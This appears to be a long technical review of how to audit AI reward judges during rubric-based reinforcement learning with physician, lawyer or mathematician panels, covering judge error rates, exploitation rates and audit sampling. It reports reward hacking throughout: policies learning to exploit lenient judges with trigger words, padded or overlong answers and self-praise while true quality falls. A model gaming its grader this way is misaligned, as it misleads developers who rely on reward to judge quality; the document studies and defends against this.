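# Auditing AI reward judges with panels of physicians, lawyers and mathematicians during training

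## Reward judges, and why training changes how often they are wrong

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, a grader scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Ordinary software can do the grading when a question has a single short answer or when tests can run the model's code. Advice to a patient, an analysis of a contract and a written proof cannot be checked this way, so developers use a second language model, called the reward judge, to grade them. The model being trained is called the policy.

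Only specialists can tell whether the judge grades such answers well, and a training run produces far more answers than they could read. In an audit, physicians, lawyers or mathematicians therefore grade a sample of the answers that the judge has already graded, and comparing the grades shows how often the judge was wrong and on what. A single audit before training, using the untrained policy's answers, would reveal little about the later stages, because training changes the answers, and with them the judge's error rate, even if the judge stays the same.

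### From verdicts to a reward

Judges of open-ended answers often work from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that usually applies to one prompt only. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe the loop in a simple form. For each prompt the policy, in their case the seven-billion-parameter open model Qwen2.5-7B, writes 16 answers. The judge, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini, marks each criterion as met or not met. The reward is the weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight:

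reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. The division keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so rewards from long and short rubrics are comparable. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Language models wrote most of their rubrics too, using reference answers.

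Suppose a patient asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug. The answer should warn that the combination can raise blood pressure and harm the kidneys (essential, weight 1.0), suggest paracetamol instead (important, 0.7) and recommend asking a pharmacist (optional, 0.3). An answer that does the last two but warns only about blood pressure should earn (0.7 + 0.3) / 2.0 = 0.5. If the judge wrongly accepts the incomplete warning, the answer earns 1.0.

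What the policy learns from that depends on the other answers to the same prompt. Gunjal and colleagues, like most of those who followed them, use an update rule called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Answers with a positive result become more likely, and those with a negative result less likely. If four answers to the ibuprofen question all give the same half-warning and the judge wrongly passes one, the rewards are 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. GRPO turns these into +1.73 for the wrongly passed answer and −0.58 for each of the others. All four deserved the same score, but the update pushes the policy towards whatever wording got one of them past the judge.

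Scoring methods vary. *MedUPS* (2026), a project on diagnosing uncommon medical cases, has its judge score four criteria from 0 to 2 and weights correctness three times as heavily as completeness. Its developers chose the weights in advance and did not test others. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results when the judge read the whole rubric and returned a single mark from 1 to 10. This is less convenient for auditors because experts have no separate verdicts to check.

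A false positive occurs when the judge accepts a criterion, or a whole answer, that the reference graders reject, as when it passes the half-warning. A false negative occurs when the judge rejects one that they accept. In *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies of automated graders, Gupta and Joshi (2026) define the false-positive rate as the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, and the false-negative rate as the share of correct answers that it rejects. Measuring either rate requires someone to determine which answers are correct. In a specialist audit, the panel of human experts does this. In much of the published work on rubric judges, one or more stronger AI models do it, and a group of such models is called an AI reference panel.

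### How rare errors become common

Suppose a judge sees 100 answers from an untrained policy, 30 of them correct. It accepts those 30 and also 3 of the 70 wrong ones, so 97 of its 100 verdicts are right. Suppose also that those 3 wrong answers share a habit the policy can easily learn, such as a confident opening line. Each of them earned the full reward, so training makes the habit more common. Late in training, the same judge might see 40 correct answers, 50 wrong ones with the confident opening and 10 other wrong ones, and accept all but the last 10. Only half its verdicts would then be right, but the average reward would have risen from 0.33 to 0.90, and a developer who watches only the reward would conclude that training is going very well.

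An error does this kind of damage only if the policy can learn to trigger it. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses random errors and finds that the policy keeps improving as long as the grader accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. The noise mostly just slows learning. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) also tested errors that follow a pattern. They trained small models to add decimal numbers, a task where every answer can be checked exactly, and deliberately corrupted the checker. Random mistakes only delayed learning, and so did a rule that rejected correct answers in a common format. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the policy learned to write imitation code with made-up output, and its accuracy fell to almost nothing. When the trigger word was "Certainly", the policy mostly kept its correct arithmetic but stalled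 at a mediocre level.

The initial error rate did not predict either outcome. Egashira and colleagues saw complete collapse even though the false-positive rate started very low. In another comparison, the error pattern with the higher initial rate did less harm. When the checker accepted near misses, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 within about 50 steps. These are toy tasks with planted flaws, but the reference is exact, so errors in the reference cannot explain the result.

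Real judges have flaws that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which 94% of a policy's outputs ended up as just the words "Thought Process:", because the judge tended to approve openings of that sort. In another case, on a mathematics benchmark, five of ten otherwise identical runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. They also cite a grader that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. Error rates may therefore drift for a second reason, which is that a policy's remaining mistakes get harder to see as it improves. Almost all the error rates in their survey come from fixed sets of answers, and they suspect that such tests understate the errors that training will expose.

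Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out exactly when a rising reward hides falling quality. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automated check decides whether an answer passes.) Let p be the probability that the judge accepts an answer, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the judge never rejects a correct answer, which they assume, then correct answers make up p(1 − q) of the policy's output. Training pushes p up. Correctness falls at the same time whenever

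p × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of p)

The left side is the loss of correct answers as errors make up more of the accepted pool, and the right side is the gain as the pool grows. If the acceptance rate rises from 60% to 70% while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 30% to 45%, the policy's true success rate drops from 42% to 38.5%.

Whether q grows at all depends on how the policy's parameters tie different kinds of answer together. Write g, h and n for the directions of parameter change that most raise the (log) probability of correct, wrongly accepted and rejected answers. Moya and colleagues show that q grows exactly when

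(h − g) · (g − n) + q‖h − g‖² > 0

The first term is positive when a step that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours wrongly accepted answers over correct ones. It can also be negative, which protects the policy. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so errors that have become more common tend to become more common still. In simulations with a very simple policy, training that began with 10% of accepted answers wrong improved both reward and correctness. When training began with 30% wrong, correctness rose for a while and then fell, and with 50% wrong it fell throughout.

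They also tested the theory on a small language model, using a digit-replacement task and a checker that looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending, so copying the hint was enough to pass. After 20 rounds of training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. This setup makes the failure very likely, and the theory assumes a fixed judge and idealized, perfectly smooth training. Its condition also describes a single moment and can stop holding later. The theory explains how the damage happens, but I would not expect anyone to use it to forecast a medical training run.

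Their negative result matters more for auditing. The full record of a training run, with every prompt, answer, verdict and gradient, has the same statistical distribution whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong, so no monitor that sees only this record can tell the two cases apart. The missing information has to come from outside the record, but a fairly small amount may help a lot. When Moya and colleagues corrected the updates using true labels for a quarter of the accepted answers, the digit model reached 95.2% correct. A specialist panel can supply labels of this kind, but physicians will make some errors, unlike the program that supplied the labels in that experiment.

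### Training against a weak judge and a strong one

Tracking a training score against a better one goes back to Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large scoring model in place of human raters and optimized a policy against a smaller one. As optimization continued, the score from the large model rose and then fell. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of comparison for rubric judges in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Reward hacking usually means that a policy raises its score without getting better at the task.

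Their reference was an AI panel of three models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. To choose training judges, they had the untrained policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answer 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts, and compared each candidate's verdicts with the panel's majority vote. They then took one judge from each end of the range. GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical verdicts and 75.8% of science verdicts. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that costs considerably more to run, agreed on 92.1% in both fields. False positives made up 10.3% of the weak judge's medical verdicts and 19.8% of its science verdicts. (These are shares of all verdicts, so they understate the false-positive rate in Gupta and Joshi's sense, which counts only the cases that deserved rejection.)

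Each judge then trained one policy on medicine and one on science. The four runs had otherwise identical settings. Each medical run used 12,519 training prompts, with 16 answers per prompt and five passes through the data, for a total of about a million graded answers.

Every 25 iterations Mahmoud and colleagues took a checkpoint, a saved copy of the policy, and had it answer the same 300 test prompts in its field. They looked at the criteria for which the policy had *just* begun to get credit: those that the training judge marked as met at this checkpoint and not at the one before. The exploitation rate is the part of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

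exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three reference models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If an answer newly earns credit for the criteria worth 1.0 and 0.3 in the ibuprofen rubric, and all three reference models reject the first, the rate for that answer is 1.0 / 1.3, or 77%. A rate of zero would mean that no newly credited criterion was rejected by all three models.

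| Training judge and field | Agreement with AI panel before training | Exploitation rate during training | Match with human experts (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 39% rising to 65% | 76.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 63% rising to 75% | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 80.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend | 80.1 |

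Under the weak judge, all three reference models would have refused about two thirds of the credit that the medical policy newly gained late in training. The training reward kept climbing while the panel's version of it levelled off. Under the strong judge, the two rewards moved together. The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong judge, although both made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. Two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, repeated the medical result with the weak judge, each beginning near 39% and rising by about 25 points.

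The rise from 39% at the first measurement to 65% is better evidence than the level at any one measurement. A criterion can gain credit between two checkpoints because the policy learned something, but also because the answer varied slightly or the judge scored a borderline case differently. Such variation probably explains part of the 39%, but it does not obviously explain the rise. A more serious weakness is that Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once. In ten identical runs with another judge, five collapsed, so a single run per configuration is weak support for any exact figure, although the agreement across three policy sizes helps.

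They also scored the medical checkpoints on HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained against the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained against the strong judge reached a higher score and stayed near it. This is a useful outside check, but another AI model, GPT-4.1, applied the rubrics instead of physicians. Even a strong judge is not enough to establish quality, since graders who saw no rubric preferred the untrained model to the medical policy trained against that judge.

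### How much of this rests on human experts

No specialist graded the answers behind those exploitation rates, but Mahmoud and colleagues measured how well the AI graders reproduced a separate set of expert labels, with roughly 3,200 pass-or-fail verdicts each in medicine and science. They used macro-F1, which averages a grader's performance on the passes and on the fails, with 100 as a perfect match. Members of the panel scored between 79.4 and 81.3, in the range of agreement between human graders on comparable benchmarks. Unanimous rejection by the panel, which is used to calculate the exploitation rate, matched the experts' fails at about 80.

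On that basis they call their exploitation rates a conservative lower bound. Requiring all three models to reject a criterion makes the count cautious, but with a match of 80, an expert might still overturn some unanimous rejections, so the bound is not strict. In addition, the experts graded answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, to different prompts and with different rubrics. Nobody knows how well the panel matches physicians on answers from a policy trained for 400 iterations to score well with GPT-4o-mini.

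Vetting a judge before training can fail to reveal how much a policy will exploit it (see the last column of the table). Measured against human experts on ordinary answers, the strong judge did as well as the reference panel, and the weak judge was only four to six points behind. A developer could reasonably have accepted that gap and chosen the cheaper, weak judge. In training, however, the exploitation rate stayed near 20% for the policy trained with the strong judge and reached 65% for the one trained with the weak judge.

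*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) finds the same divergence, again with an AI model as the reference. Yang and colleagues trained a policy on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and every 20 steps they had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade it at twenty times the price. The stronger model's scores peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's scores kept rising to 72%. In science, the stronger model's scores fell about 22 points from their peak. Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias in the reference judge would shift its whole curve up or down, but could not make it fall while the other curve rises. That seems right, but they concede that it does not rule out a reference judge whose own errors change as the policy changes, which is the hardest possibility to exclude when every judge is an AI.

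Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided part of the problem by adding a known flaw to the judge. They raised its score whenever an answer showed a chosen feature, such as self-praise, so they knew what the policy was exploiting. In six of eight combinations of feature and dataset, the policy found this bonus, between steps 68 and 478. In the other two it never did, possibly because its answers so rarely showed the feature. With the self-praise bonus, a policy trained on HealthBench scored 36.1 on that benchmark, against 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus. They still measured true quality with an AI judge, the same model without the bonus.

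Direct evidence from specialists is scarce even in medicine. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) searched the literature up to January 2026 and found 49 healthcare studies that used AI models as judges. Three used the judge to supply a training signal. One, on health communication in Vietnamese, had no human experts check the judge. Another, on reports about cardiac well-being, did not specify its experts. The third, on clinical documentation, had two clinicians as experts. None showed that training against a judge improved any clinical outcome.

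The search closed before most of the experiments on rubric judges came out, so the count is out of date. The newer work is not obviously different. For example, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric rewards published in September, ran its medical experiments on public benchmarks with language models as judges and no human subjects.

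## Deciding what the audit should measure

Suppose a developer is training an assistant that answers patients' health questions. An inexpensive AI model judges each answer against a rubric of about 20 criteria, and the developer can pay physicians to grade about 150 answers per audit. That is a tiny fraction of the answers in a training run, so the developer has to choose what to ask the physicians. Asking whether the reward "works" is too vague, because the judge may misapply a good rubric or correctly apply a bad one, and these faults need different fixes.

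### Three questions and the grading each one needs

To check whether the judge applies the rubric correctly, the developer has physicians grade the same answers against the same criteria and compares each verdict with the judge's. In the ibuprofen example, a physician would reject the incomplete warning that the judge accepted. This comparison does not test whether the rubric should also have asked about other medicines.

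To test whether the rubric captures quality, physicians grade whole answers without seeing the rubric, and the developer checks whether the answers they rate highly also have high rubric scores. Those rubric scores should be based on physicians' verdicts on each criterion, not the AI judge's, because otherwise the judge's mistakes would look like flaws in the rubric. The same physician can do both gradings but has to give the overall grade first, since reading the rubric could influence it.

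To find out whether the policy has improved, physicians compare two answers to the same prompt from different checkpoints, without knowing which is which. With 150 outputs, the developer can make at most 75 such pairs. The comparison shows whether training has helped, but if the physicians prefer the older answers, it does not show why. For that, the developer needs the other two gradings:

| | Overall grades agree with the rubric scores | Overall grades disagree with the rubric scores |
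|---|---|---|
| **Physicians confirm the judge's verdicts** | The reward is sound on these answers. Continue training and audit again later. | The rubric is at fault. Add, rewrite or regroup criteria. A better judge would not help. |
| **Physicians overturn many of the judge's verdicts** | The judge is at fault. Replace it or change its instructions, and keep the rubric. | Both are at fault. Repair the rubric first, because a new judge has to be tested on the final criteria. |

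The developer can then use the comparison of checkpoints to decide where to resume training after the repair. If physicians still prefer the newer answers, training can resume from the current checkpoint. If they prefer the older ones, it should probably resume from an earlier checkpoint.

### When a correctly applied rubric rewards worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues separated the rubric from the judge in a similar way, using a panel of three AI models instead of physicians. The panel compared answers from the medical policy trained against the strong judge with answers from the untrained model on 500 prompts. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. On 432 prompts, the panel had a majority winner both with and without the rubric. The trained policy won with the rubric and lost without it on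 304 of those, and the opposite happened on only 8.

The panel's ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest a reason. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91, and the answers became nearly three times as long. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or unwanted content.

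However, the graders without a rubric were still told to give a mark for conciseness and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one, which may account for part of the gap. On HealthBench, where penalties carry more weight, the trained policy won with the rubric and lost without it on 33% of the decided prompts, compared with 70% before. That fits the explanation, although the prompts were also different.

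*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found the same reversal using two sets of criteria. The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics, with a reward that added up the rubric points. They measured coverage on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria, which resemble the training rubrics, and appropriateness on separate criteria that training never used, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Physicians wrote the criteria, but an AI model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded the answers.

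The researchers attribute the problem to adding up points across criteria. One training prompt comes from a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, and its rubric has 32 criteria worth 233 points. Listing urgent warning signs earns 10 points, restating that the pain followed an accident earns 8, and describing whiplash as a common injury earns 7. An answer that omits the warning signs can more than make up the loss with the two easier remarks. An answer that misses an emergency referral also loses a small part of the reward, which it can recover by being long and collecting easy points. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and, according to the AI judge, failed both of the physicians' criteria, including one that the referral not get lost in verbose text.

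The researchers then put the criteria into groups, without changing their wording, and awarded a group's points only if the answer met every criterion in it:

reward = (W₁a₁ + W₂a₂ + … + Wₖaₖ) / (W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₖ)

Here W is the total weight of a group, and a is 1 if the answer meets all of the group's criteria and 0 if it misses any. In the car-accident rubric, the group on recognizing an emergency is worth 59 points, so missing any part of it costs a quarter of the reward. Easy points in a group that the policy otherwise fails earn nothing. Points from other groups can still offset the loss, which may be why the repair was only partial:

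| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Points added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Points added up, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Points added up, plus one criterion on fit to the question | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Rewritten groups, plus the criterion on fit | 43.1 | 35.3 |

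Grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and shortening the answers recovered almost none. The study presents this as an alternative to Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that rubrics leave out important failings, but the table supports both explanations. Adding one criterion, which asks the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, helped almost as much as grouping, and the two together helped most. That criterion closely resembles what the appropriateness score measures, so some of its benefit comes from training the policy on nearly the same thing it is scored on. All of these trained policies still scored below the untrained model.

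The measured loss also depends on the AI grader. It was 28 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 8 with a model from the training judge's own family. In a separate test on HealthBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians nearly as well as they agreed with one another, scoring 0.62 to their 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement. On criteria about complex responses, it scored 0.45 to their 0.57.

In science, two AI graders without a rubric gave opposite verdicts on the same kind of training. Among the pairs with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer in about 1%, and GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, chose it in 90%. The trained answers were more complete and more repetitive, and the graders seem to have weighed those qualities differently. Physicians could split the same way, so the developer should tell them beforehand how to weigh completeness against length, or ask for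 a separate mark for each.

### Which judge errors do the most damage

When physicians overturn a judge's verdicts, the kind of error matters as well as the number. A false positive rewards a bad answer, which makes the policy more likely to repeat it. After a false negative, the policy can often find another good answer that passes. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a study of how to test automatic graders before training, therefore treats false positives as more directly connected to reward hacking.

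Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case of false negatives in an arithmetic task by rejecting every correct answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and another added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, so the errors had only delayed them. But such habits would be a new problem in a medical assistant, and if a judge rejected every answer on some topic, the policy could learn nothing about it.

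Random errors mostly just slow learning. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) added random errors to the rewards of a model learning to write short programs. With error rates up to 20%, the model finished within about one percentage point of one trained on clean rewards, although the true loss could be larger given the margins of error. Avoiding false positives also matters less when errors are random. Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that random false negatives did more harm than random false positives on school mathematics.

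For a recurring false positive, the developer can also check whether answers containing the pattern are otherwise good. Egashira and colleagues measured this as the average true advantage of those answers over others to the same question. Rewarding a pattern that was common from the start led to collapse when the pattern went with worse answers, and to stalled performance when it went with better ones. Physicians' grades would allow a similar comparison for, say, answers that open with a long disclaimer.

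The most precise evidence on direction comes from a task where a program can compute the correct answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) used access rules that allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to work out exactly which features determined each decision. A four-billion-parameter model had to explain decisions, and the true reward measured how well the features it cited matched the real reasons. The researchers trained the model against this reward and against checkers with known flaws, and the program scored every answer.

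Training on the exact reward raised the true score from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. One flawed checker tested only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, and ignored superfluous ones. The policy trained against it learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features where three were enough. That checker's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. Another checker used an outdated copy of the rules and gave scores that were much too low, but it still ranked explanations almost correctly. Policies trained against it ended with true scores of 0.875 and 0.840, about as good as with the exact reward.

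Two properties of a checker accounted for much of the difference. Its selection error is the probability that it prefers the worse of two answers, with a tie counting as half an error. Its signed gap is its average score minus the true score, so a positive gap means that it is too generous. In the first set of runs, the damage to the true score was roughly

damage ≈ β × s × u

where s is the selection error and u is the share of training steps in which answers to the same prompt received different rewards. (If all the rewards are equal, GRPO has nothing to learn from.) The factor β was 1.81 for generous checkers and 0.77 for harsh ones, so the same amount of misranking did 2.3 times as much damage when the checker was generous.

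Arunkumar and colleagues fitted this formula after the first runs had finished. When they repeated the experiment with other software and a second model, generous checkers again did more damage for the same amount of misranking, but the estimated ratio of 3.2 had an uncertainty range of 1.0 to 10.5. The checker that ignored padding did less than half as much damage as before. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size, and the training evidence comes from small models on one kind of task. One checker, itself a language model, had a selection error of 0.090 and scored slightly too low, but did no measurable harm in its single run.

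Random errors were harmful in this experiment. When the checker misread each feature with a probability of 15%, the true score ended at 0.678, almost as low as with padding. With ten features, such a checker misreads at least one feature in about 80% of explanations. A low error rate per criterion can therefore still mean errors in most answers. Similarly, a medical judge that errs independently on 10% of criteria makes at least one mistake in 88% of answers when the rubric has 20 criteria.

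To estimate selection error, the developer needs physicians to grade at least two answers to the same prompt. Suppose they rank one answer above the other in 40 pairs, and the judge reverses 6 of these rankings and gives equal scores in 4. If each tie counts as half an error, the selection error is (6 + 2) / 40, or 20%. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend a harsh checker over a generous one if the developer has to choose. For a medical judge, this could mean instructing it to reject a criterion when in doubt.

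### What an overall score can hide

The clearest comparison with human experts here comes from law. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, entered three AI models in the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public procurement. Each model wrote a judgment on the same case. The official examining committee graded the three texts, and so did an AI judge, GPT-4o, which had the committee's criteria and a correct legal analysis to work from. Scores are in the order GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a Polish model:

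| Part of the grade | Examining committee | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Use of legal provisions (out of 30) | 0, 0, 0 | 28, 28, 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (out of 30) | 5, 8, 4 | 27, 27, 25 |
| Style and language (out of 10) | 7, 7, 3 | 8, 8, 8 |
| Total (out of 100) | 37, 30, 8 | 88, 90, 85 |

The judge gave all three judgments similarly good totals. The committee considered all three failures, one much worse than the others, with citations of provisions that did not exist or did not apply. Yet the judge was within a point of the committee on style and language for two of the three texts. If a rubric has many style and language criteria, a judge could agree with experts on most verdicts and still miss the errors that matter most. The medical developer should therefore report agreement separately for essential criteria and for each type of criterion.

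Three texts on one case are a small sample, the judge is an older model, and nobody had trained the writers against it. The exam is evidence of a judge's blind spots, but not of how training exploits them. The committee said the judgments looked legally valid at first and proved unsound only on closer reading. A physician grading without a rubric could be misled in the same way by skimming a fluent answer, so an overall grade should come with a written reason.

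### When software can replace the panel

Experts are too expensive to use on anything that a program can check reliably. A formal proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a proof written in its language, so mathematicians don't have to search the proof for gaps, but they do have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the problem in the prompt. Experts still have to read proofs written in ordinary prose and any solution whose reasoning matters as much as its result. In the access-rule experiment, a checker that used only the final decision did no better than chance at telling good explanations from bad ones.

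A test suite for computer code is less conclusive than a proof checker, because wrong code can pass if no test covers the mistake. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies such errors in a widely used set of programming problems and stresses that they persist from one attempt to the next, so training can reward the same mistake repeatedly. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a finding by Rajan that 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, accept an incorrect repair. A test suite can replace the panel if someone has first checked which mistakes it misses. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* checks for them by running a stricter checker on the same outputs, but notes that passing the stricter checker doesn't prove the code correct either.

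In medicine and law, software can do part of the work, such as recalculating a dose or looking up whether a cited article of law exists. A lookup would have caught the invented provisions in the Polish exam, but not the real provisions that the models applied to the wrong point.

### What to put in writing before grading starts

Suppose the physicians check all 20 criteria in all 150 answers, giving 3,000 verdicts. The judge credited 1,800 criteria, and the physicians reject 270 of those. It rejected the other 1,200, and the physicians accept 90 of them. The 270 false positives are 9% of all verdicts, 15% of the criteria the judge credited, and about 20% of the criteria that deserved rejection. Each figure is a legitimate error rate, and a developer who chooses among them after the audit will be tempted to report the 9%.

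The same temptation applies to thresholds. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* registered two in advance for testing whether its rewritten groups kept their lead when a penalty held the policy close to the untrained model. The lead had to be at least 10 points under a weak penalty and at least 5 under a strong one. It was 11.1 and 4.3. Because the thresholds were on record, the paper reports that the strong-penalty test failed and that the researchers narrowed their claim after seeing the results.

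The medical developer's plan could read as follows:

- **Unit graded:** one criterion in one answer, which the physician marks as met or not met. Overall grades and comparisons of checkpoints are secondary results.
- **Primary number:** the share of the judge's credits, by weight, that physicians reject. This describes what training is rewarding.
- **Threshold:** 20%, which the upper end of the margin of error must not exceed. In addition, the judge must never credit an emergency referral that physicians find missing. (The Polish exam has a similar double rule: a candidate needs at least 50 points and no cardinal errors.)
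- **Decision:** if the result breaks either rule, the developer pauses training and uses the other gradings to decide whether to repair the judge, the rubric or both.

The 20% is only an illustration, since none of these studies establishes a safe level for a medical assistant. A developer could set the figure by having physicians grade the untrained policy's answers first, then deciding how much worse than that starting point it will accept.

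## Choosing which outputs the experts grade

Physicians' grades apply only to the kind of answers they have read, so the medical developer should take its 150 answers from the latest checkpoint of the policy it is training. The judge is no longer rewarding answers from an earlier checkpoint or a public benchmark, though these may be easier to get and sometimes come with expert grades. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, for example, the gap between the training judge's score and the stronger AI judge's score was 29 points when the stronger judge's score peaked and grew to 44 as that score fell, so an audit at the peak would have missed the 15-point increase.

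Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake, again using AI models as the reference, and found that the share of each type barely changed during training. Physicians may therefore be able to learn which types of mistake to expect from a sample of the untrained policy's answers, but not how common mistakes will become.

The simplest source is the training log, which already holds the policy's recent answers and the judge's scores. These are the answers that changed the policy. Answers to prompts outside the training set show whether a habit has spread beyond the prompts on which the policy learned it. The developer should choose between these pools before sampling, because the results will apply only to the pool sampled.

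### What to put in the sample

A random draw from the whole pool represents everything in proportion, but it spends most of the physicians' time on ordinary answers. The usual remedy is to divide the pool into groups, called strata, and draw at random within each one, at a higher rate where errors matter more. Six kinds of draw are useful in an audit of a reward judge:

| Draw | What it can show | What it cannot show |
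|---|---|---|
| Random outputs from the whole pool | How often the judge is wrong overall, including errors nobody thought to look for | Much about anything rare |
| Highest-scoring outputs | The errors that training rewards most | Good answers that the judge scored low |
| Criteria credited only since the last checkpoint | What the policy has recently learned to get past the judge | Errors the judge has made from the start |
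| Outputs on which an AI reference panel disputes the judge | Many errors for few gradings | Errors that the panel and the judge share |
| Rare high-stakes prompts | Whether the judge passes dangerous answers | How common its errors are elsewhere |
| Rejected outputs | Good answers that the judge turns down (false negatives) | Bad answers that it rewards |

*Chasing the Tail* (2025), a paper on rubric-based rewards, argues that the outcome of training depends on the reward's accuracy among the best answers rather than its average accuracy. This is a reason for experts to grade the highest-scoring outputs. With GRPO, "highest-scoring" should mean highest among the answers to the same prompt, because the update compares those answers. Ranking across all prompts would fill the group with answers to easy questions, including some where every answer earned full marks and the policy learned nothing.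 If many answers reach the maximum score, the developer can sample from those, as in an audit of perfect-score proofs at the AI company MiniMax.

Newly credited criteria are a good place to look for errors. Mahmoud and colleagues base their exploitation rate on these criteria, and it reached 65% in the medical run with the weak judge. To list them, the developer needs the policy's answers to the same prompts at two successive checkpoints. But a criterion that the judge has wrongly credited at every checkpoint never counts as new, so this stratum can appear free of errors while an old error continues.

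High-stakes prompts should be sampled separately because a random sample will usually miss them. If 1% of prompts describe a possible emergency, a random sample of 50 outputs has a 60% chance of containing none. Physicians can list the topics that count as high-stakes, and the developer can then search the prompts for them. The developer should search the prompts rather than the answers, because an answer that doesn't address an emergency may not contain any of the words that would identify it. If the developer writes extra emergency prompts for the audit, it should report those results separately, because those prompts weren't part of the pool.

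Rejected outputs are worth including even if physicians check every criterion. A high-scoring answer usually misses a few criteria, so physicians can check some of the judge's rejections there. But a judge can also reject whole answers, for example because they use an unfamiliar format or follow a newer guideline, and these low-scoring answers would hardly ever appear in a sample of top-scoring outputs.

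An output can belong to several groups at once, such as a top-scoring answer to an emergency prompt that the AI panel disputes. The developer can fix the order of the groups in advance and put each output in the first one that fits. Or it can let the draws from different groups overlap and calculate each output's total chance of selection. An output with a 5% chance in one draw and a 20% chance in another, independent draw has a 1 − (0.95 × 0.80) = 24% chance of entering the audit.

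### From a lopsided sample to an overall rate

Suppose the latest checkpoint has produced 10,000 outputs, of which 2,000 are top-scoring and 8,000 are not. For simplicity, the judge gives each output a single verdict. Physicians grade random samples of 100 top-scoring outputs and 50 of the others. They find that the judge was wrong on 20 of the 100 and 2 of the 50.

Adding these up gives 22 errors in 150 outputs, or 14.7%. This overstates the judge's overall error rate, because two thirds of the sample came from one fifth of the pool. The correction uses each output's inclusion probability, the known chance that it had of entering the sample. That chance was 100 in 2,000 (5%) for top-scoring outputs and 50 in 8,000 (0.625%) for the others. Each graded output therefore stands for 20 outputs in the first group and for 160 in the second:

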